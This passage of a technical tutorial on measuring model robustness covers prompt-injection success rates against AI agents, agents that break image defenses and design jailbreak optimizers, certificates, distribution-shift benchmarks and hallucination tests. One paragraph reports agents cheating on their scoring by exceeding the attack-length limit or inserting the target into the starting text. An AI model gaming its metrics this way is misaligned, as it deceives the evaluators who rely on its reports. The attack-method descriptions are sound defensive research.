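which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate is a little lower for ten and much lower for a hundred.

The likeliest reason is that some targets are much easier than others. A target here is a task for the agent together with the harmful action that the attacker wants. If target *i* falls to each attempt with probability *q*<sub>i</sub>, the success rate over *T* targets is

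$$S(k)=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-q_i)^k\big]$$

Attacks succeed on easy targets within the first few attempts, and further attempts on those targets add nothing. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding on 63% of the targets and no chance on the rest, the formula gives success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the measured rates.

This close fit doesn't show that 37% of the targets are safe. A target that falls once in 10,000 attempts has only a 1% chance of falling in a hundred, so the test can't distinguish it from an invulnerable one. The curve would also flatten if the attacks were similar, because a target that resists one trick resists every attack that relies on it. In either case, repeating these attacks is no longer worthwhile, but new ones might still work on the remaining targets. Anthropic acknowledged this in the model's system card (the developer's published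 report on its tests of the model), where it said it expected determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses to do better.

Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models were scoring close to the maximum. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Because the tests differ, the table can be used to compare measured and predicted rates within a row, but not to rank Opus 4.5 against the other models.

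| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding test | 0.56% | 32.5% after 200 | 67% |

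Results on such tests vary widely between models from different developers. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported Gray Swan results ranging from 2.3% within 15 attacks for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The newer benchmark is a static test, because its attacks come from a contest against other models. Opus 5's 2.0% therefore applies to an attacker who reuses known attacks. The coding test in the last row is closer to an adaptive test, because it uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by search and reinforcement learning. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 of them, although only about 45 of the 8,000 attempts worked. But Gray Swan had trained the attacker on earlier models, so one trained on Opus 5 itself might break more scenarios.

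Counts out of 40 are also noisy. When Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, was given a safeguard that screens what it reads, the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, while the success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%. The safeguard is unlikely to have helped the attacker, so the rise is probably noise.

A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 8 of 40 coding scenarios but in 71 of 129 web browsing scenarios, even though attackers had only ten attempts at each browsing scenario. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts, but that 17.8% of single attempts worked when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, and the success rate there reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

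If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). With its strongest safeguards, Opus 5 withstood every attack in all 129 browsing scenarios, which is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios. This bound applies only to attackers of the same strength. Anthropic points out that its tests favor the attacker in one respect, since real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and risk being detected when they try repeatedly.

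### AI agents that attack image defenses

If expert labor is the main limit on testing, AI agents could remove that limit. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents can do this work. Each agent is given the paper and code for an image defense and has to produce adversarial examples that beat it.

To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of effort. They kept 51 working implementations from 46 papers and added 24 defenses from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyze.

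The best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course defenses but only 37% of the real ones. Results on the course defenses were also a poor guide to results on the real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the course defenses, 75% and 79%, but Sonnet broke 13% of the real defenses and Opus 30%. Some of the real defenses had published breaks that the models might have seen in training. But giving an agent the earlier attack paper hardly helped it, so memory probably doesn't explain much of the success. Both models are old as of late 2026, and current agents would probably do better.

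These figures help a tester judge how strongly an agent's failure to break a defense suggests that the defense is robust. Suppose 90% of new defenses are breakable and an agent breaks 40% of the breakable ones. If the agent fails on a defense, the chance that the defense is breakable drops only from 90% to 84%. If an agent that breaks 95% of the breakable ones fails, the chance drops to 31%. So before relying on an agent's failure, the tester should run the agent on defenses with known breaks, preferably ones published after its training data ends.

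### Agents that design attack algorithms

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, gave agents a different job. Instead of writing attack texts, the agent writes the optimization algorithm that searches for them. It starts with code and results for 33 published attacks, most of them relatives of GCG, the token-replacement attack. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Read the existing algorithms and their scores.
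2. Write a new or modified algorithm.
3. Run it on a set of training targets with a fixed amount of computation.
4. Use the results to plan the next version.

In the main experiment, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, and each training target was a random sequence of ten tokens that the attacked model had to output. Random targets favor better optimizers and leave little room for tricks that depend on the target's meaning. The agent worked through about 100 versions on three small models.

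Panfilov and colleagues then ran the best new algorithm on MetaSecAlign, the 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist injected instructions. The attacker had white-box access and had to make the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The new algorithm succeeded on all 50 held-out instructions, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm with automatically tuned settings.

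The search attack of Nasr and colleagues had already succeeded against this model on 96% of a different set of tasks, so neither figure was the first strong result. Printing one fixed word is also a narrow goal. The result is more interesting as a comparison of optimizers, because the algorithm was not developed on this model or on prompt injection. The older methods also got much better with more effort. A conference abstract by Panfilov and colleagues, probably from an earlier version of the work, reports 56% for the best baseline instead of 82%.

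#### How much came from the library

The agents depended heavily on the published attacks. In a separate comparison, Panfilov and colleagues gave the agents only GCG and internet access. The table lists the lowest loss each agent reached on the training targets, where lower is better.

| Agent | GCG only | All 33 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

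Given only GCG, Opus found and used another published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. Even with the full library, most of the progress came from combining and tuning published methods. Opus made its best algorithm by merging two of its earlier versions, both built from published parts, and then changing the settings dozens of times. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to escape when a search got stuck.

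The library covers the ordinary problem of finding tokens that lower a loss, but it may contain nothing useful against a new architecture, such as one with an attention bias based on where each token came from. In that case, an agent's performance without the library may be the better guide.

The agents also cheated. In one run, after Opus ran out of legitimate improvements, it lengthened the attack text beyond the permitted limit and started each search from the previous best answer. GPT-5.5 put the target sequence into the starting text, which gave an excellent score without a better optimizer. Separate code therefore has to check the limits, as in the ensemble case, and score the attacks on held-out targets.

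#### Should this be the minimum bar?

Panfilov and colleagues propose that every new defense should at least withstand attacks developed by such agents. This is a good way to reject bad defenses. A valid attack counts no matter who designed it, and an agent can spend as many hours on the baseline as on the new defense, which human attackers rarely do. The proposal also fits what developers already do. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, and gives as one reason that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

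But how high the bar is depends on the agent. With the same library, Kimi K2.6 roughly matched Opus on the held-out random targets, while GLM-5.1 did worse than the best published attack with tuned settings. A report that a defense "survived automated attack" is therefore of little use unless it includes the agent, the library, the number of versions tried and the computation per version. The proposal also assumes a score that the agent can improve step by step. A defense that masks gradients or fools the judge can make that score misleading, so evaluators have to run the checks on failed attacks first.

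The 100% result didn't really come from the adaptive testing that the proposal calls for, because the agent designed the algorithm without seeing MetaSecAlign. In a second, adaptive experiment, Opus worked directly against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content, using a single harmful request for development. Its best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best published attack. That is good evidence that agents can improve on standard optimizers, but neither experiment involved a defense with an unusual architecture. For now, an agent's attack on such a defense should supplement a human expert's work.

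### Certificates as a bound from below

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an input within a given budget alters the network's label for it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and with a certificate. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Once the two bounds nearly meet, as they did for the small five-layer network on RobustBench, further attacks are pointless because they can barely lower the upper bound.

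#### Deriving the radius for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for almost any classifier *f*. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs *f* on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Let *p*, which must exceed one half, be the probability that *f* gives this label to a noisy copy of the image *x*. The radius follows in four steps:

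1. Let *A* be the set of all images to which *f* gives this label. A noisy copy of *x* lands in *A* with probability *p*. The proof uses no other fact about *f*, so it has to allow for the worst possible *A*.
2. An attacker who changes *x* by δ, with Euclidean length *r*, moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the set that loses the most probability is a half-space, which means everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
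3. Only the noise along δ now matters, and that is a single Gaussian variable. Let Φ(*t*) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For the half-space to have probability *p*, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from *x*.
4. After the attack, the boundary is closer by *r*, so the probability of the original label is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

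The original label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that *r* must be smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.326 and the certified radius is about 0.58 in the ℓ2 norm, for pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5 could reduce the label's probability from 99% to 63% at worst, so the vote would still pick the same label.

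The tester has to estimate *p* from a finite number of noisy copies and use the lower end of its confidence interval. If all 100 copies get the same label, *p* is at least 0.97 with 95% confidence, and the radius is only 0.47. Raising that lower bound to 0.99 takes about 300 copies that all get the same label.

A radius of 0.58 is also small compared with the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A change within that budget can have an ℓ2 length three times the radius, so the certificate covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.7/255. Covering the full 8/255 with *p* = 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, three quarters of the brightness range, which would make most pictures unrecognizable.

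#### Why new architectures rarely have one

The main alternative to smoothing is to bound the possible outputs of each layer in turn, given the permitted changes to the input. Every new component needs its own bounds, and the bounds tend to get looser from layer to layer. For example, if a value lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts the difference between that value and itself anywhere from −1 to 1, although it is always 0. A component like CrossMax would have this problem because it subtracts scores that all depend on the same pixels. Training a network to keep its bounds tight helps, but usually lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

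Smoothing avoids this difficulty, since the proof requires no knowledge of the architecture. However, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network run without noise. The network also has to recognize very noisy images, which usually means retraining it, and each prediction takes hundreds of runs. These requirements are hard to accept for a designer who promotes a change to the architecture because it adds little training or computation.

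Randomized smoothing also works on the unmodified network, so a certificate for the new design alone doesn't show a gain. The designer would have to smooth both networks with the same σ and compare their certified accuracies. More designers should try this, because no later attack can lower either figure. Since both figures are lower bounds, a difference shows that one design allows a stronger guarantee, but doesn't prove that the true values differ. This comparison isn't available for jailbreaks, because there is no perturbation budget to certify.

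## Measuring accidental errors of image classifiers under distribution shift

Accidental changes such as fog can far exceed the budgets that attacks and certificates cover. For these changes, the tester compares the average-case errors of the defended network and its baseline on images from a shifted distribution *D′*, again using McNemar's test. Choosing *D′* is hard because a network can perform well under one shift and fail under another.

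There are three main choices of test input. Synthetic corruptions use software to add effects such as noise or simulated fog to ordinary test images. Natural shifts come from unaltered photographs collected in a different way. The third choice is images of things for which the classifier has no label. The classifier should reject these images.

### Synthetic corruptions

The best-known corruption test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image network. If *E*<sub>s,c</sub> is the error rate at severity *s* of corruption *c*, the corruption error (CE) and the mean corruption error (mCE) are

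$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac1{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

Relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted errors first, so it measures how much the network deteriorates. Here is an invented example with only two corruptions, where each error rate is an average over the five severities:

| | Clean error | Fog | Brightness |
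|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Newer network | 20% | 68% | 42% |

The newer network's corruption errors are 68/80 = 85% and 42/60 = 70%, so its mCE is 77.5%. Its relative errors are 48/40 = 120% and 22/20 = 110%, which average 115%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet in every column but loses more accuracy when images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, but robustness measured by relative mCE appeared to decline from AlexNet to the ResNets.

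Those scores are now out of date. By 2023, Liu and colleagues had measured an mCE of 34.7% for a large vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a bigger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images.

Two practical details can distort a comparison. Papers prepare ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out, so both networks should be tested on the same files. At severity 5, the highest level, the damage often hides the object, so *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out.

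A bigger problem is that ImageNet-C no longer tests many networks on unfamiliar corruptions. Its corruptions were new to networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, but many networks now train on huge web collections full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found close matches for ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, one such collection. Their replacement benchmark uses six distortions that should be rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. It has 16 broad classes, so random guessing gives about 6% accuracy.

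| | ImageNet accuracy (%) | LAION-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a large Transformer | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, a large convolutional network | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1 |
| Best human observer | – | 55.2 |
| Average human observer | – | 47.0 |

All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. The human observers saw each image for only 2.5 seconds, and the best networks may have relied partly on background that people ignore. At the highest severity of one distortion, small pasted patches cover about 92% of the object.

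Rankings on the two benchmarks agree only moderately. Among 40 networks, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so the benchmarks order about one pair of networks in six differently. LAION-C's distortions are too artificial to predict error rates in real use, but they better test whether a web-trained network can handle something new.

### Natural shifts

Natural-shift tests use real images, so the tester doesn't have to guess how well a software filter imitates real conditions. The last three tests below belong to WILDS, a collection of datasets from practical applications.

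| Test set | What differs from the training data |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure |
| ObjectNet | Objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Animal photographs from camera traps in new places |
| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images from later years |
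| Camelyon17-WILDS | Tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data |

ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Comparing a network's accuracy on ImageNet-R with its ordinary 1,000-class accuracy would therefore mix the effect of the distribution shift with the effect of having fewer classes to choose from, which makes the task easier. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) avoids this by restricting the network's predictions to those 200 classes on both ImageNet-R and the ordinary images.

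### Accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts

A network that gets better at ordinary photographs usually gets better at shifted ones too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore separate accuracy from robustness. Let acc₁ be accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. Effective robustness is

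$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where β gives the shifted accuracy that is typical of standard networks with the same ordinary accuracy. To find β, the tester plots many standard networks and fits a line. The points fall much closer to a straight line after a transformation such as Φ⁻¹, the inverse Gaussian function from the smoothing certificate, which gives

$$\beta(a)=\Phi\big(k\,\Phi^{-1}(a)+b\big)$$

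with slope *k* and intercept *b*.

Suppose the fit gives *k* = 1 and *b* = −0.4. A baseline network scores 80% on ordinary images and 67% on shifted ones, which puts it on the line. A modified version scores 84% and 73%, a gain of 6 points under shift. A standard network with 84% ordinary accuracy would be expected to score 72.4% under shift, since Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.84) − 0.4) = Φ(0.594) = 0.724. The modification's effective robustness is therefore only 0.6 points. The 6-point gain is still valuable, and Taori and colleagues call it relative robustness. They want a useful change to score above zero on both measures, because effective robustness can rise even when both accuracies fall.

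Some papers use the term "effective robustness" for a different measure. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. In the example, that ratio would rise from 0.84 to 0.86 for a network that stayed exactly on the line, so the ratio can improve through higher ordinary accuracy alone. The paper also compares networks at equal ordinary accuracy, using snapshots from different points in training, which avoids the problem.

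#### How far the line can be trusted

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift with more than 3,000 trained models. For 219 ImageNet models, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variance in transformed ImageNetV2 accuracy. On several shifts, models stayed on the same line when their architecture, settings or length of training changed. Taori and colleagues likewise found that new architectures added little beyond their higher ordinary accuracy. Much larger training sets sometimes helped, typically by one or two percentage points. Anyone who claims that an architecture reduces accidental errors should therefore expect to be asked for its effective robustness, which is its accuracy under shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

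The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data does not always hold. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the two accuracies negatively correlated. Effective robustness means little without a good linear fit, so the tester has to compare the defended network with a matched baseline instead, using several training runs of each.

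*Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) makes such a matched comparison for ConvNeXt-C4, a ConvNeXt whose structure accounts for quarter-turn rotations. On Camelyon17, it beats the ordinary ConvNeXt by 2.25 points overall and leads on nine of ten held-out hospital slides. These results are encouraging, but the overall lead is small next to the spread that Miller and colleagues found. When the networks are trained on one set of pet photographs and tested on a different set of dog photographs, ConvNeXt-C4 leads by 15.26 points. How much of that lead is effective robustness depends on its lead on the original pet photographs.

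#### Corruption scores and natural errors

Corruption scores are a poor substitute for natural tests. Across the non-standard networks that Taori and colleagues examined, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde give an example in their 2022 survey, *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*. Under natural shifts, CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, kept about 94% of its accuracy, while EfficientNet-L2, a conventional classifier with a large training set, kept about 81%. Under artificial shifts the order reversed, with CLIP keeping about 68% and EfficientNet-L2 about 82%.

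*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a strong correlation between performance under synthetic and real corruptions, but only for networks that label every pixel and for real corruptions such as bad weather. It doesn't show whether noise and blur predict errors on any new collection of photographs.

Synthetic corruptions can also help a tester decide which images to check in the real world. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked images by how much probability each of 44 classifiers gave the correct label under synthetic corruption. They then tested the classifiers on photographs of the same images on a screen or in print. The riskiest 20% of images contained 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture. When images were ranked by confidence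 on the clean image instead, the riskiest 20% contained 58% and 36% of the failures.

### ImageNet-A and the network that chose it

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered, labeled photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The photographers weren't trying to mislead anyone, but the selection targets that particular network.

Suppose networks A and B each classify 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and both misclassify 250 of the same photographs. If the filtered test set contains only A's 300 mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores 17%, because B classifies 50 of them correctly. If it contains only B's mistakes, the scores swap, even though the two networks are equally accurate on the full set.

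Liu and colleagues' measurements show this effect. A standard ResNet-50 with 75.9% ordinary accuracy scored 0.1% on ImageNet-A. VGG-13, an older network with only 69.6% ordinary accuracy, scored 2.2%. A ResNet-50 trained by a different method scored 4.0%, although its ordinary accuracy was slightly lower than the standard version's. A designer who modifies ResNet-50 and retrains it will probably beat the original on ImageNet-A even if the modification itself has no effect.

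Scores on ImageNet-A also rise steeply for networks more accurate than ResNet-50, which was used to filter the images. By 2023, a large pretrained ConvNeXt had reached 59.8%. Taori and colleagues found that above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A, so a big gain on this test can reflect a small general improvement. A fair comparison needs a baseline that was not used in the filtering and has about the same ordinary accuracy.

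### Inputs from no known class

A classifier trained on 1,000 categories has no correct label for an object outside them. It needs a score *s*(*x*) for how familiar the input looks, often the highest class probability, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold *t*. ImageNet-O, a set of images from classes absent from ImageNet, is one test of this ability.

Call images from known classes the positives. The true-positive rate is the share of known images that the classifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of unknown images that it accepts by mistake. The ROC curve plots one against the other as the threshold moves. The area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a random known image *x* gets a higher score than a random unknown image *u*, with ties counting half:

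$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr\big[s(x)>s(u)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr\big[s(x)=s(u)\big]$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The second common metric, FPR95, fixes the threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of known images:

$$\mathrm{FPR95}=\Pr\big[s(u)\ge t\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \Pr\big[s(x)\ge t\big]=0.95$$

Take 20 known and 10 unknown images, and two networks whose scores fall as follows:

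| Network | Order of the scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 known images above all the unknown ones, 2 below them all | 0.90 | 100% |
| B | All known images above 9 unknown ones and below the tenth | 0.90 | 10% |

In both cases, the known image scores higher in 180 of the 200 possible pairs, so AUROC doesn't distinguish the two networks. But network A can accept 19 of the 20 known images only if its threshold is below the score of every unknown image, which means it rejects none of the unknown images.

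Some papers treat the unknown images as the positives. FPR95 is then the share of known images that the classifier rejects when it rejects 95% of the unknown ones, and the results here become 10% for A and 100% for B. A report should state which convention it uses. It should also state which unknown images it tested, because a picture of random static is usually much easier to reject than a dog of an unlisted breed.

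A deployed system's confidence threshold has to be set on ordinary validation images, because nobody knows in advance which unknown objects the system will encounter. A shift can cause wrong rejections at that threshold even when accuracy stays the same. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a change to the image lowers a network's confidence in a correct label from 0.9 to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the system now rejects an image it still classifies correctly. Testers should therefore also report how many shifted images from known classes the system wrongly rejects.

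### Why one severity is not enough

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten levels of noise to the MNIST digits and compared more than 20 training methods on the same small network. CAD and Mixup are meant to help networks generalize to new conditions. The table gives percent accuracy for the three models from each method that did best at level 4.

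| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |

A test that stopped at level 4 would rank CAD first, although its lead over Mixup is within the measurement error. Extending the test to level 5 would put Mixup first, more than 10 points ahead of CAD. Across all the models, Li, Hong and colleagues found that those that did best under mild noise were often significantly worse than others under strong noise. They saw a similar pattern on small photographs with simulated low light. Larger networks reduced the differences at high severity but did not remove the pattern.

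These datasets are small, and the comparison is between training methods, not architectures, but a modified architecture could behave the same way. Robustness curves for both networks, with corruption severity in place of the perturbation budget, show whether the ranking changes as severity increases. Averaging over ImageNet-C's five severity levels can hide such a change.

### Common sources of a false gain

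**Training on the test corruptions.** Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned a large network on LAION-C's distortions, using different photographs from those in the test. Its accuracy on the vertical-lines distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and from 19.4% to 90.0% at the highest severity. The network had learned that distortion, so the gain is weak evidence of how it would handle another. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training and ask researchers to disclose it. They provide an extra corruption in each of their four categories for designers to use in tuning. Shared images cause a similar problem, so the researchers who tested ConvNeXt-C4 on dogs first removed 501 images that appeared in both the pet and dog datasets.

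**Different pretraining data.** *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares architectures with and without pretraining. These are its average scores on real-world datasets:

| Network | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 47.0 | 67.5 |
| Vision Transformer | 50.6 | 70.9 |

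Of the four architectures, ResNet-18 ranks first without pretraining and last with it. Pretraining adds between 8 and 21 points, while the architectures differ by at most 9 points when all are pretrained or all are trained from scratch. A pretrained new design would therefore beat an old one trained from scratch almost regardless of whether the design itself is better.

An average can hide a severe failure. On LAION-C, the Transformer BEiT-v2-L averages 47.7% accuracy and a smaller vision Transformer averages 47.1%. When geometric shapes cover the image, BEiT scores 11.8%, not far above guessing, while the smaller network scores 42.4%. (The paper's tables conflict for another network on this distortion, so the exact figures need confirmation.) For a user whose camera view is often obstructed, the score on this distortion matters far more than the average. FMoW-WILDS addresses this problem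 by scoring each model on the region of the world where it does worst. For corruptions, the report should include at least the lowest score and the largest drop from the baseline.

Choosing the shift after seeing the results can make a useless modification look like an improvement. ImageNet-C alone has 75 combinations of corruption and severity, and such a modification will beat its baseline on some of them by chance. As with the threat model, designers should therefore specify the datasets, severities and scoring rule in their claim before testing starts. For example, they might predict at least 2 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and no loss above 3 points on any ImageNet-C corruption at any severity.

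## Measuring hallucination on inputs nobody designed to mislead

Language models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, so the tester needs to compare the modified model with its baseline on inputs from ordinary use. This is harder than with image classifiers because many false answers have nothing to do with a misleading input, and because a model can avoid false answers by answering less often.

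### Three sources of false answers

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues, derives a lower limit on such errors for a base model, which has only learned to predict text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is another use of the Good–Turing estimate, because the number of facts seen once indicates how many were never seen. The limit assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the training data, so it doesn't apply to a model that always answers "I don't know".

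A model that can state a fact correctly may still get it wrong because of the question's wording or the surrounding text. It may also get it wrong by chance, because it draws each token at random from a probability distribution. To tell these cases apart, a tester can ask each question in several wordings and run each wording several times. The table gives invented counts of wrong answers in ten runs.

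| Question | Plain wording | With a typing error | After long irrelevant text | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | Missing knowledge |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Misleading context |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Sampling |

Only question 2 resembles an attack, because a change to the input turned a right answer into a wrong one. A pattern like question 1's can have other explanations. The model may have learned a falsehood from its training data or be poor at the task. DeepSeek-V3, for example, failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably. The model may also have stored a fact that it can't recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026) checks for this by supplying the text where the fact originally appeared.

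Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, measured how often three small models fail on questions they can answer. They kept only questions that a model got right in all of six attempts, then changed the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Known questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4–12% |
| A request written in the voice of an invented person | 4–13% |
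| A story with typing errors about a weak student | 4–14% |
| Three false answers to other questions | 11–24% |

The ranges cover the three models and two sets of trivia questions. Even a harmless instruction caused errors, but the first three changes also cut the worked examples in the prompt from three to one, which may explain some of those errors. The story also implied that a mediocre score was good enough, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of typos. Since no real users wrote these prompts, the rates don't show how often the models make such errors in real use.

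Whether a model gets a question wrong despite knowing the answer or because it lacks the knowledge matters for choosing a remedy. When Simhi and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to be factual despite any problems in the text, this corrected 9–51% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew, but only 1–3% of those due to missing knowledge. Making a model more resistant to misleading inputs would probably also correct far more of the first kind of error than the second.

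### Collecting the inputs

A test of chance-adversarial inputs needs prompts that people really write, or changes that resemble what people do by accident.

| Input | How to collect it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Logged user prompts | Draw them at random, remove personal details and have people establish the right answers | Discarding unclear prompts may discard the misleading ones |
| Paraphrases and typing errors | Ask people to put a question in their own words, and copy typical slips from the logs | A new wording can change the right answer |
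| Rare entities | Choose people, places and products that few documents mention | These mostly test missing knowledge |
| Unintended false premises | Keep logged questions that rest on a mistake | The right response is to point out the mistake |
| Long irrelevant context | Put the question after an unrelated conversation or document | The added text must not contain or change the answer |

A related case is a question about a supplied document that lacks the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) includes such questions to see whether a model invents the missing value.

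Existing benchmarks are of limited use here because their designers remove ambiguity. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, for example, requires every question to be precise and to have exactly one answer that doesn't change over time. This makes grading easier but removes some of the wordings that mislead by chance. A tester can use a precise version of each question to establish the answer and pair it with naturally worded variants. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* does some of this by varying how closely a question follows the source text and the order in which it names entities.

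The tester also has to know how common each kind of input is. Suppose 2% of prompts contain a misleading slip, and a modification cuts the error rate on those prompts from 20% to 10%. The overall error rate then falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Ten wordings of one question don't count as ten independent trials, just as restarts on one image don't.

### The selection trap

Testers can save money by keeping only the prompts that the baseline just got wrong, but this can make a useless modification look excellent. Suppose a modification has no effect, and the baseline and the modified model each err on a random 10% of trials. The tester runs the baseline on 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 it failed, and runs the modified model on those. On these 100 prompts, the baseline's error rate is 100% and the modified model's is about 10%.

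Drawing fresh samples from both models solves the problem here, since each then fails on about 10 of the 100 prompts. Fresh samples are not enough if a model fails on some prompts every time. Suppose two equally good models each always fail on 50 of the 1,000 prompts, drawn independently at random for each model, and fail by chance on one in 19 of the rest. Both again have an error rate of 10%. The 100 prompts the baseline failed on include all 50 that it always fails on, so on a fresh run it fails on about 53 of the 100, while the other model fails on about 10.

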